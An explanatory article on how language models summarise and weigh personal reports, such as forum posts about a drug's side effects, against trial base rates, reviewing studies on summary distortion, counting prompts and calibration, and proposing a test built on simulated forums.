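Since recent models calculate well from clear numbers, the simplest precaution is to turn the posts into a count before asking for an answer. A model given "60 of 200 forum posters, counting each person once" and "20 of 400 trial participants" can compare two figures of the same kind. The sixty stories no longer take up sixty times as much space as the trial, though the model still has to account for who chooses to post.

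## Summarising many reports without distorting them

Turning a thread into a count such as "60 of 200 forum posters" takes work. A model can instead summarise the posts in a paragraph, as shopping and travel sites now do with reviews. Someone who reads only that paragraph can't tell what the model changed or left out.

### How summaries change what people wrote

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often a summary changes the tone of the original. They had six models summarise 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics, one at a time, and 1,000 news interviews. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models with about 3 to 27 billion parameters, all much less capable than current ones. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative.

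UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, states that the summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases, but that figure is an average over both reviews and interviews. For the reviews alone, the six models' rates average 22.4% and range from 14.5% to 34.5%. For the interviews, the average is 30.5%.

Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini's labels had matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of the originals and, independently, 8% of the summaries, the labels would differ about 15% of the time even if every summary were faithful. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label. Still, three of the six models had rates of change between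 14.5% and 16%, which could be largely due to labelling errors.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down how summaries by four of the models changed the sentiment of reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, so they didn't mainly make the products look better.

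To test the effect on shoppers, the researchers showed 70 people either original reviews or summaries that had wrongly become positive. People chose the product about 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes one distorted summary from the study, of a review by a customer who began by praising a tablet and ended by returning it. The summary presented the tablet's faults as minor drawbacks.

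UC San Diego's announcement opens with the claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. The gap was 32 percentage points, and it applies only to summaries the researchers picked because they were wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a distorted summary can change what people buy, but it doesn't estimate the effect of a typical summary. One peer reviewer objected that nobody had compared the models with human summarisers, who change emphasis too.

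*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.94 in the summaries and 0.71 in the reviews. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where a guest most needs a warning.

The size of that gap is doubtful because the scoring tool, VADER, adds up the scores of positive and negative words and then compresses the total. A paragraph that lists many good points therefore scores close to 1 even if it also mentions faults, so an accurate summary of mostly happy guests could score higher than the average of their reviews. Polite wording has a similar effect. "Some guests found the rooms dated" contains little that VADER would count as negative, even if those guests were furious.

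### Who gets left out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries leave out unusual opinions. The researchers collected written opinions on ten public questions from 3,000 Americans, 300 per question, and had 18 models summarise them. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

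For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked the writers whether they thought they disagreed with most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers instead used software to find opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

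These gaps are small, and some are reasonable. For example, a summary of 1,000 opinions can safely omit an unusual contributor's use of AI to help ferment kombucha. The scoring model is also imperfect, since its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own ratings, though the figure for the best general-purpose model was only about 0.20.

When a model summarises reports about a medicine, the rarest report may be the most important. If 60 people on a forum report insomnia and one reports a seizure, a summary that keeps only the common themes will leave out the seizure. A model should therefore look for serious events separately before summarising.

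### From 350 posts to one estimate

Suppose a search for drug X returns 350 posts. On one forum, 60 people with insomnia wrote 150 of them, all about their sleep, and the other 140 people wrote 170. The remaining 30 are copies of insomnia posts that appeared on other sites under new names. In total, 180 of the 350 posts, or 51%, mention insomnia. A model can get from these counts to a defensible answer in seven steps.

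| Step | What the model does for drug X | What happens if it skips the step |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Asks how many people taking drug X get insomnia | It may answer how many posters have insomnia instead |
| Make one record per person | Combines each person's posts | People who post often count several times |
| Remove copies | Drops the 30 reposts | Each copy looks like another patient |
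| Count | Finds 60 people out of 200 | It has only an impression, such as "many users" |
| Correct for who posts | Lowers 30% to 12.5% | It treats the forum as a random sample |
| Add the base rate | Combines the forum with the trial to get 5.7% | It relies on a correction that could be far out |
| Write | Gives both counts and explains the gap | Readers who see 30% elsewhere won't know which figure to believe |

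Mistakes in the second and third steps can be large. If the model removed the copies but counted posts instead of people, it would get 150 of 320, or 47%. If it made one record per account but kept the copies, it would get 90 of 230, or 39%. Neither error is obvious in the finished summary, because every post describes a real person's bad nights.

The model should choose its question before it reads the reports, because the question determines what to record from each one. If the question is about insomnia on drug X, the model should record whether the writer took the drug, at what dose, when the insomnia began and what happened if they stopped taking it. It should also record "slept well" separately from "didn't mention sleep", which a yes-or-no field would merge. Keeping the writer's exact words lets the model check doubtful cases later.

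Removing copies also protects against fakes. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) studies the summaries that Amazon puts above its customer reviews. Amazon's system extracts keywords that many reviews mention and judges the sentiment of the reviews that contain them. A small language model then writes the summary. Paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits at length, so their reviews are more likely to contain the keywords. A genuine customer's review that describes an unusual fault, such as a faulty hinge, may have no influence on the summary.

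Zhai and Ching found that when a product was more likely to have fake reviews, its summary was more positive relative to its average star rating. They mostly had to infer which products had fake reviews, for example from a site that grades the credibility of reviews. The pattern disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more to buy. This supports their explanation that fake reviews made the summaries more positive. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't solve the problem, because the fakes are similar but not identical. A model could instead flag groups of similar posts and check the accounts behind them.

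A model summarising tens of thousands of posts may have to work from a sample. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) proposes choosing a small set that keeps the proportions of the whole. Software labels every post by sentiment, emotion and topic, and sets a target number for each label. It then goes through the posts in order of relevance and adds each one unless the target for one of its labels is already full. If 30% of 20,000 posts were about insomnia, a sample of 200 would contain 60 of them.

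A sample that matches the forum's proportions keeps its selection bias, so the model still has to correct for who posts. It can also miss rare events. If one post in 20,000 describes a seizure, its share of a 200-post sample is 0.01 posts, which rounds to zero. This is another reason to search the full set for serious harms first.

### Asking a model to count before it writes

A model can also do some of this work within a single request. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested what they call frequency-framed prompting, which borrows Gigerenzer's idea that people reason better about counts than about probabilities. They told the model to determine how many reviews are positive and how many negative, and then write a summary that "accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions".

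The researchers built 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews, each set about one product. A third of the sets had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a third were 75% positive and a third were 75% negative. They built another 900 sets of 30 political tweets in the same proportions. Five models summarised the sets with and without the counting instruction.

The instruction worked best when the prompt also included a request to think step by step or to be fair. The table shows the results for product reviews with the step-by-step prompt. The mismatch score measures how much the mix of opinions in a summary differs from the mix in the reviews, so lower is better. A summary counts as unfair if it under-represents one side.

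| Model | Mismatch without counting | Mismatch with counting | Unfair without counting | Unfair with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8 | 30.7 | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2 | 25.9 | 55.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 28.0 | 54.9% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 30.0 | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 | 28.0 | 58.2% | 55.6% |

The gains were modest, and more than half of the summaries were still unfair. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got worse. In one example it skipped the counting and went straight to its assessment, while the 70B version counted first as instructed. When the prompt didn't also tell the models to think step by step, asking for a count raised the share of unfair summaries for four of the five models.

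The best results came from a prompt that supplied the true counts. Huang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because users rarely have the counts. But a system that has already made one record per person can count the records with ordinary software and give the model a figure such as "60 of 200", so the model does not have to count and write at the same time.

With almost every model and prompt, about 66.7% of the tweet summaries were unfair, and the same share of tweet sets had an uneven split. The models may have given both sides equal space whatever the split. If so, the counting prompt's request for a "balanced" summary may not help. Giving equal space to people who slept badly and people who didn't would make the forum's 30% look like 50%.

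### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, take the decision about what the group thinks away from the model that writes the summary. They tested the method on film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. A large model first reduces each review to a list of opinions about seven aspects of the film, such as "pacing: negative". The system then looks for the overall description of the film that disagrees least with all the lists:

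D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

Here ω is one possible description, such as "good performances, poor pacing", and K₁ to Kₙ are the reviewers' lists. The distance d measures how much the description disagrees with one reviewer, and f combines the distances into a total. The system chooses the description with the smallest total, and if several tie, it averages them. A language model then turns each merged opinion into a sentence and the sentences into a paragraph.

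In the comparison method, Fusion-of-N, a model receives all the reviews and is instructed to combine them as it writes. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they covered the important and disputed opinions.

| Model writing the summary | Model combines the reviews | Opinions merged first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 |
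| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 |

Merging the opinions first greatly improved the results of the two Llama models but made almost no difference to the Qwen models. These small models had an easier task because a model with 72 billion parameters had already extracted the opinions. GPT-5 scored 7.03 for coverage when it combined the reviews itself. Its score for showing disagreement was 6.66 without merging and 5.35 when it worked from merged opinions with an extra fusion step. A strong model may therefore lose useful detail if it sees only the merged opinions.

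The method is also a poor fit for questions about frequency. Suppose f adds up the distances, and the 140 forum posters without insomnia all said that they slept well. The description "causes insomnia" would contradict 140 reports and "doesn't cause insomnia" would contradict 60, so the system would choose the second and leave out the 60. If the 140 had not mentioned sleep, no report would contradict the 60, and the system would choose "causes insomnia". Neither result includes the proportion the model needs, 60 of 200. For drug X, the useful part of the method is the first stage, which turns each person's words into a record before anyone writes a summary.

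### Google's "What People Suggest"

Google launched the search feature "What People Suggest" in March 2025. It used AI to sort online discussions of a health condition into themes, with links to the original posts. Google's example was someone with arthritis who wanted to know how others with the condition exercise.

Critics objected to a Google search feature that gave prominence to summaries of medical advice from amateurs. News outlets reported in March 2026 that Google had removed the feature. Google said the removal had nothing to do with quality or safety, so the removal is not evidence that the summaries were inaccurate or had harmed anyone.

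The arthritis example is a sensible use of personal reports, because other patients know which exercises they can do and what hurts. The same design would work badly for side effects unless it gave a base rate for each theme, such as "trouble sleeping".

### Choosing the words

Even after careful counting, one careless sentence can undo the work. Compare three ways to report the forum:

- "30% of people get insomnia on drug X."
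- "Many users report insomnia on drug X."
- "On one forum, 60 of 200 people who posted about drug X reported insomnia, but in a trial only 20 of 400 people taking it did, probably because people who sleep badly are more likely to post."

The first sentence is false, because the 30% describes people who posted. The second is true but leaves readers to guess what "many" means, and it would still be true if 60 people had posted out of a million taking the drug. Words for frequency are unreliable even when they have an official meaning. In European medicine leaflets, "common" means that a side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, which few readers would guess. The third sentence is longer, but it tells readers who was counted and why the two figures differ.

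Evidence from advertising suggests that adding "individual experiences vary" to a summary of personal reports does little to stop readers from treating those reports as typical. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, tested ads in which customers described their success with a product. Some ads carried the disclaimer "Results not typical". Others carried a stronger one saying that the testimonials came from a few people and that readers were unlikely to have similar results. Neither disclaimer did enough to stop people from believing that the results were representative.

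The FTC let advertisers rely on such disclaimers until 2009, when it revised its guides on endorsements. Under the current guides, last revised in 2023, an advertiser who can't show that a customer's result is typical should clearly state what people can generally expect. For example, an ad in which a woman has lost 50 pounds might add that most women who use the product for six months lose at least 15. The guides still allow a disclaimer if the advertiser has good evidence that it works. A separate FTC rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones, since October 2024.

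The FTC's guides are about advertising, and a model that answers a question about side effects usually isn't selling anything. The FTC tested success stories, and people may respond differently to stories of harm. But a model can easily copy the FTC's remedy. If it quotes someone who lay awake until four, it should give the trial's 5% figure in the same paragraph, where a reader of the story will see it.

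### What the stories are still good for

Posts can describe whether people lie awake for hours or wake too early, and what the next day at work is like. A trial's table won't include these details, and may have only one row for insomnia, with two numbers in it. A user who knows what other people have noticed may find it easier to describe their own symptoms to a doctor.

Posts also show how people cope. Several posters might write that they moved the tablet to the morning and slept better. A model can pass this on as something people have tried, but sleep often improves by itself, so it shouldn't say that the change works. It can suggest asking a doctor or pharmacist, who will know whether the timing matters for this drug. Posts can prompt other questions too, such as whether a lower dose is possible or whether another medicine might be causing the problem.

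The choice of quotations matters as much as the wording around them. A writer would naturally pick the post about the night before a daughter's wedding, which would make insomnia on drug X seem worse than most of the 60 described. A model could instead pick at random from the records, or choose one mild and one severe case and label them as such. If it quotes people who slept badly, it should also mention any others on the forum who reported no trouble.

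### A full answer about drug X

Suppose a user writes that they are about to start drug X, have seen many people online complain of insomnia, and want to know if the drug causes it. A model that has followed the seven steps could answer:

> Most people who take drug X don't get insomnia. In a trial, 20 of 400 people taking it did (5%), compared with 12 of 400 taking a placebo (3%). The difference could be due to chance, so it isn't certain that the drug causes insomnia at all. On one forum, 60 of the 200 people who posted about the drug reported insomnia, but people who are sleeping badly probably have more reason to post, so I wouldn't expect 30% of everyone taking it to have this problem. Using both sources and allowing for who posts, I estimate that about 6 in 100 people taking the drug have insomnia, with a plausible range of 4 to 8. That includes people who would have slept badly anyway.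 It could be too low if the trial missed milder cases, and your own risk is probably higher if you already have trouble sleeping. Some people on the forum describe lying awake until three or four in the morning. A few say they slept better after they started taking the tablet in the morning, but I found no study that tested this. Your doctor or pharmacist can advise you on what time of day to take it and what to do if you can't sleep. It may help to note how you sleep for a week before you start, so that you can tell whether anything changes. If you do have trouble, it's best to talk to them before you stop the drug or change the dose.

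The answer starts with the trial because the user has already seen the complaints. It gives the combined estimate as "about 6 in 100" because 5.7% would suggest more precision than the evidence has. It suggests keeping a sleep record because the forum posters mostly lacked a comparison with their own sleep before the drug.

For the many users who will want something shorter, the model could write, "In a trial, about 5 in 100 people taking drug X had insomnia, compared with 3 in 100 on placebo. Forums make it look more common, probably because people who sleep badly are more likely to post."

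## Testing whether a model's weighting is calibrated

The sample answer about drug X makes three claims that need separate tests. It states that 60 of 200 forum posters reported insomnia, estimates that about 6 in 100 people taking the drug have it, and gives a plausible range of 4 to 8 in 100.

| What to test | What to compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | What it states about the posts, and the posts themselves | "A few posters slept badly," when 60 of 200 did |
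| The estimate | The model's rate and the true rate among everyone taking the drug | "30% of people get insomnia," when 5% do |
| The stated confidence | The model's ranges and how often they contain the true rate | Ranges labelled 95% that contain the true rate 65% of the time |

A model can summarize personal reports accurately and still draw the wrong estimate from them. For example, it might correctly report that 30% of posters on a forum about a drug had insomnia, but if it then gives 30% as the rate for everyone taking the drug, that estimate could be six times too high. A tester who only compares the model's summaries with the posts will miss this error.

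### Does the summary match the posts?

Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, proposed a score for how widely reviewers share the opinions in a summary. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each sentence in the summary, software decides which reviews imply it and works out their share of the total.
2. A sentence scores zero if it follows from merely having bought the product, such as "It is a shoe."
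3. A sentence also scores zero if an earlier sentence already implies it.
4. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

As a formula, for m reviews x and n sentences y:

prevalence = (1 / mn) × Σₖ τₖ ρₖ Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yₖ)

C is 1 if review xᵢ implies sentence yₖ and 0 otherwise. τₖ is 0 for a trivial sentence, ρₖ is 0 for a repeated one, and each is otherwise 1. Suppose a summary of the drug X forum reads "Some people sleep badly on it. They have insomnia. They take drug X." The first sentence scores 0.30 because 60 of the 200 posters support it. The second repeats the first and the third is trivial, so both score 0 and the summary's average score is 0.10.

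Malon applied the score to summaries of 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each.

| Summary | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Sentences picked from the reviews at random | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Written or assembled by four automatic systems | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Most widely supported sentences, picked one at a time | 0.47 |

Summaries written by people did only slightly better than random sentences. Malon attributes this to people being unable to remember and count every opinion in a large set of reviews, which is more convincing for hundreds of reviews than for eight. A person may also have a good reason to include something that only one customer noticed. The 0.47 is probably somewhat inflated, because the same software picked and scored the sentences, and it agreed with human judgements only about 80% of the time. Still, the results are a good reason not to grade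 a model by how closely its summary resembles a person's.

The score has two serious drawbacks for side effects. First, if a summary contains only "Some people sleep badly on it" and scores 0.30, adding "One person had a seizure" halves the score to 0.15, although a reader would want to know about the seizure. Malon recognised this problem, using the example of a product that catches fire, and suggested searching the reviews for such risks separately. Second, no single post implies "60 of 200 posters reported insomnia," so on a strict reading that sentence would score zero, even though it is the most informative one in the summary.

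Later methods fix parts of this. *FactSim* (2026) breaks the reviews and the summary into short claims, then looks for common claims that the summary leaves out and summary claims that no review made. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote that customers recommended a pendant, a claim it had inferred from their generally happy tone. Huang and colleagues also describe a version of their counting method in which one model counts the opinions, another writes the summary, a third compares the summary with the counts, and a fourth revises it.

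Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, developed a test that takes proportions into account. They collected 50 answers that a model gave to the same question and a summary of those answers. They then hid a word in a new answer and had a second model guess it twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should match. A good summary scored higher on this test than one with some details missing 94% of the time. A language model asked to rate the summaries rated the good one higher 48% of the time.

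In another comparison, one summary gave a percentage for each possible answer and the other just listed the answers with "or" between them. The summary with percentages scored higher on the hidden-word test 83% of the time, but the model rated it higher only 38% of the time. The rating model had only 7 billion parameters, so a current one might do better. Even so, a tester shouldn't rely on a model's overall rating to check whether a summary has the right proportions. The hidden-word test was designed for a model's own answers, but a tester could adapt it by hiding words in forum posts that the summariser never saw.

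Numbers in a summary are easier to check. *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (2026) describes a system that groups similar texts and has a language model label a sample from each group. It keeps sampling until the estimates are precise enough, then gives the share of texts with each label and a confidence interval. A tester could compare that share with the summary's "30% of posters." The interval applies only to the share of posts, not to the rate among patients.

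### How much evidence an estimate is worth

Two models can both answer 5.7% for drug X but weigh the evidence so differently that reading ten more posts might leave one model's answer unchanged and completely change the other's. Weihan Li and colleagues measured this difference with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest that a coin lands heads half the time, but the next toss should change an estimate based on two tosses far more than one based on 40.

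The researchers gave a model some evidence about a coin, added new tosses and recorded its final estimate of the chance of heads. They repeated this with different shares of heads in the old and new evidence and fitted the results to a line:

final estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

- π is the share of heads in the old evidence.
- κ is the share of heads in the new tosses.
- a is how much the final estimate changes when π changes.
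- S is how much it changes when κ changes.
- c is a constant.

If there are m new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is:

w = m × a / S

This weight is the number of new tosses that the old evidence is worth to the model. For someone who applies Bayes's rule, it equals the number of old tosses. With 64 old tosses, 16 new ones and a starting belief worth two tosses, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.20, so the weight is 16 × 64/16 = 64. A model with an a of 0.50 and an S of 0.35 would have a weight of about 23, so it would revise its estimate too easily.

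| How the model got 64 tosses | What they were worth |
|---|---|
| Every toss written out, nine open models | 20 to 53 tosses |
| A summary of the counts, nine open models | 9 to 151 tosses |
| Either form, after reasoning, three open models | 58 to 67 tosses |

The written-out tosses and the summary contain the same evidence, so the models should have given them the same weight. The nine models had between 8 and 397 billion parameters, and the largest came no closer to the correct weight of 64 than the smallest. The weight also changed with the wording of the question. One model gave a summary of 64 tosses a weight of 128 when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and 42 when asked for the chance of heads on the next one.

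Reasoning corrected the weights because the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They usually added correctly but often miscounted the tosses. When they read 64 written-out tosses, they reached the correct answer 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 94% to 99% when they read a summary. When they miscounted, they generally answered from the wrong count, which is another reason to let ordinary software do the counting.

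Newer commercial models did better. Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons a little, gave 64 tosses a weight of 66 whether they were written out or summarized, and Gemini 4 Argon gave them 58 to 64. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning turned off, gave written-out tosses a weight of 67 to 72 but summarized ones only 39 to 49. All three gave very little weight to a bare rate. When a source said the chance of heads was 25%, they gave the statement the weight of only 0.7 to 2.1 tosses. Some of this discounting is reasonable, because the source wasn't always reliable and 16 new tosses can show it was wrong. But the low weight is another reason to give a model "20 of 400" instead of "5%."

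The coin tosses show that a model can misjudge the weight of even simple evidence, and that changing only the format of the evidence can change the weight the model gives it. They can't show whether a model gives forum posts the right weight, because each toss is independent and nobody chooses which tosses to report. The drug X forum's 200 posts should count as only about 27 randomly chosen patients, but a model that treated posts like coin tosses would count them as 200.

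The method could still work for posts if the tester counted 27, rather than 200, as the correct weight. The tester would show a model the forum and then the results for 50 randomly chosen patients, and repeat this with slightly different rates in the forum and the results. π would be the forum's rate, corrected for the posting ratio R. If a is 0.35 and S is 0.65, the weight is 50 × 0.35/0.65, or 27, which is correct. If a is 0.80 and S is 0.20, the weight is 200, and the model is treating every poster as a randomly chosen patient.

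### A proposed test with artificial forums

This test is a new proposal and has no results yet. It uses artificial forums because nobody knows the true rate or the posting ratio for a real forum.

A program simulates 10,000 people taking a fictional drug and assigns them insomnia at a chosen rate. It then selects who posts, using a chosen R. A language model turns each poster's record into a post, and a separate check confirms that the post matches the record. The program also simulates a trial by drawing other people at random from the same population. The model under test reads the posts and the trial result, then estimates the insomnia rate among everyone taking the drug, with a 95% range.

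The table shows how many of 200 posters would report insomnia on average.

| True rate | R = 1 | R = 3 | R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 27 | 59 |
| 20% | 40 | 86 | 133 |

A drug with a true rate of 5% and 59 cases on its forum looks much worse than one with a true rate of 20% and 40 cases. A model that simply repeats the share of posters would rank the two drugs in the wrong order.

The test must also give the model some information about who posts. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses a similar simulator for people's ratings of a language model's answers. The simulator's counts, like the forum's, give only two equations for three unknowns: the true rate, the chance that a satisfied user responds and the chance that a dissatisfied one does. For the artificial forums, the extra information could be trial and forum counts for other side effects, such as headache.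 Some forums should come without this information, and the correct response for those is a very wide range.

R should vary from forum to forum, so a model can't do well by always dividing by 3. In the simulator for ratings, response rates differed between groups of questions, and a statistical method that assumed the same rates everywhere gave poor estimates.

A full version would cross five features:

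- a true rate of 5% or 20%
- an R of 1, 3 or 8
- no trial, a trial of 40 people or a trial of 400
- 50 or 200 posts
- plain or vivid wording

That makes 72 combinations, and 20 new forums for each would make 1,440.

The tester can also take one finished forum and change a single feature at a time. The next table shows the results for drug X, using the precision-weighted calculation that combined its forum and trial. R is about 3 unless the table gives another value, which has the same relative uncertainty.

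| Change | Correct estimate |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.7% |
| The same facts in more vivid language | 5.7% |
| Copies of existing posts added | 5.7% |
| 20,000 posters, with the same 30% reporting insomnia | 5.7% |
| R is about 8 | 5.0% |
| The trial found 40 cases in 400 people | 10.2% |
| The trial found 2 cases in 40 people | 8.8% |

Vivid wording and copies should have no effect, and multiplying the number of posters by a hundred should have almost none. The trial's result, the trial's size and R should all change the estimate. The last row is especially useful because the trial's rate is still 5%, so a model that uses the rate but not the number of participants will give the same answer for a trial of 40 people as for a trial of 400.

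Jhang measured how much a stated base rate affected a model's answer by converting both to log odds and finding the slope of the answer against the rate. The base rate in those problems was exact, so the correct slope was 1. For drug X, the correct slope is lower because the trial is uncertain. When the trial's result goes from 20 cases to 40, the log odds of the model's estimate should move about 0.85 times as far as the trial's. The slope would be near zero if the model gave no weight to the trial, and 1 if it gave no weight to the forum.

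No measured effect will be exactly zero, because models answer the same question slightly differently when it is reworded. Li and colleagues measured how much harmless rewording changed a model's answers and treated any effect smaller than that as zero. The same rule would work for vividness. If swapping "I had insomnia" for "I couldn't sleep" moves the average answer by 0.3 percentage points, a vividness effect of 0.2 points can be treated as zero.

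### Scoring the estimates

A tester can score an estimate by treating it as a forecast. If a model gives 30% as the rate of insomnia, it is also giving each randomly chosen person taking the drug a 30% chance of having it. The Brier score for one person is the squared difference between that probability and what happened, counting insomnia as 1 and no insomnia as 0. Lower is better. If the true rate is p and the model's estimate is q, the average score is:

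expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last part, p × (1 − p), is the same for every model, because even someone who knew the true rate couldn't tell which people would have insomnia. With a true rate of 5%, this part is 0.0475.

| Estimate | Expected Brier score | Part due to the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1100 | 0.0625 |
| 6% | 0.0476 | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.0500 | 0.0025 |

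An estimate of 30% scores 0.11 and an estimate of 6% scores about 0.048, but the part of the score due to error is 625 times as large for the 30% estimate. The tester of an artificial forum knows the true rate, so calculating this part directly is better than simulating individual patients. A simulation would need about 7,600 patients before the difference in score between estimates of 5% and 6% reached two standard errors.

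The Brier score penalises models only lightly for underestimating a rare harm. When the true rate is 5%, it treats estimates of 1% and 9% as equally wrong, although 1% is too low by a factor of five and 9% is less than twice the true rate. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises the 1% estimate 3.6 times as heavily as the 9% estimate. It also gives an infinite penalty to a model that puts the risk at zero if the side effect occurs. A test about side effects should probably report both scores.

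Brier scores from different tests aren't comparable, because they include error that no model can avoid, and the amount depends on the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored how well models' stated confidence matched whether their answers were right. The best score was 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A model that gave a terrible estimate of 30% for drug X would score 0.11, which is nearly as good.

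*ConfidenceBench* also shows why calibration needs more than one measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 83% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76%, but they had the same Brier score because Claude's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. The usual measure of that match groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that stated 76% confidence in every answer and was right 76% of the time would get a perfect result on this measure, but its confidence would not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.18.

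### Scoring the ranges

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives a 95% range for each of 1,000 artificial forums, about 950 of those ranges should contain the true rate. A lower share means the model is overconfident.

Many models are overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the year's shortage of silver. The models could first search a collection of news articles, and they answered each question with a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. For every model, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained it.

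| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. More reasoning usually helped too, raising Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%. The models did worst on very large numbers, but several also had trouble with values between 0 and 1, which include rates like the 5% for drug X.

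Asking a model for a range with a higher confidence level may not make the range more likely to contain the answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models on rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time and its 99% ranges 64% of the time. Those models are old, but a tester can easily repeat the check on newer ones by asking for both 80% and 95% ranges and seeing whether the 95% ranges contain more of the true rates.

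Coverage alone is easy to game. A model that answers "between 0% and 100%" for every forum has perfect coverage and is useless. The Winkler score, which both studies used, adds a penalty for width:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the range misses

Here α is the probability that the range should miss, so 2 / α is 40 for a 95% range. If the range contains the true rate, the distance is zero. With a true rate of 5%, measured in percentage points:

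| Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 24% to 37% | 13 | 40 × 19 = 760 | 773 |

A standard formula gives the range from 24% to 37% for 60 cases among 200 people, assuming the posters are a random sample. That range misses by so much that it is worse than no information. Qin and Andriushchenko applied the score to logarithms of the values so that questions with huge answers wouldn't dominate the average. Doing the same for side effects would stop common ones from outweighing rare ones.

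Epstein and colleagues also showed how to correct overconfident ranges without retraining the model. On practice questions with known answers, they measured how far each true value fell outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside. With 99 practice forums, a tester would sort these distances and widen every later 95% range by the 95th smallest. The method brought coverage close to the intended level for every model in their main experiment, but it guarantees coverage only if the later forums resemble the practice ones. A correction learned from forums where R was about 3 could fail on a thread called "Insomnia on drug X?", where R might be much higher.

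True rates must vary for a similar reason. If every artificial drug caused insomnia in 5% of people, a model that always answered "4% to 6%" would have perfect coverage without reading anything. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that calibration can be checked under selection bias by simulating both the outcomes and how people enter a sample. In the standard check, each simulated dataset gets a new true rate, and the tester records where that rate falls in the model's stated probability distribution. Over many datasets, a tenth of the true rates should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If most fall near the bottom, the model is overestimating risks, as it would if it failed to correct for who posts.

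### Cases that the reports should win

In the drug X example, a model that ignored the forum and repeated the trial's 5% would be within a percentage point of the best estimate. If every test case were similar, that model would score very well without weighing any personal reports. A good test needs many cases where repeating the base rate is wrong.

Some tests can use posts from a fair sample. Suppose a clinic asks 200 randomly chosen patients to post about their sleep, and all of them do, so R is 1. If 30 of the 200 report insomnia and a trial of 40 people found 2 cases, the correct estimate is about 14%, close to the posters' 15% and far from the trial's 5%. The posts could look just like those on an ordinary forum, so a model would have to notice how the clinic collected them.

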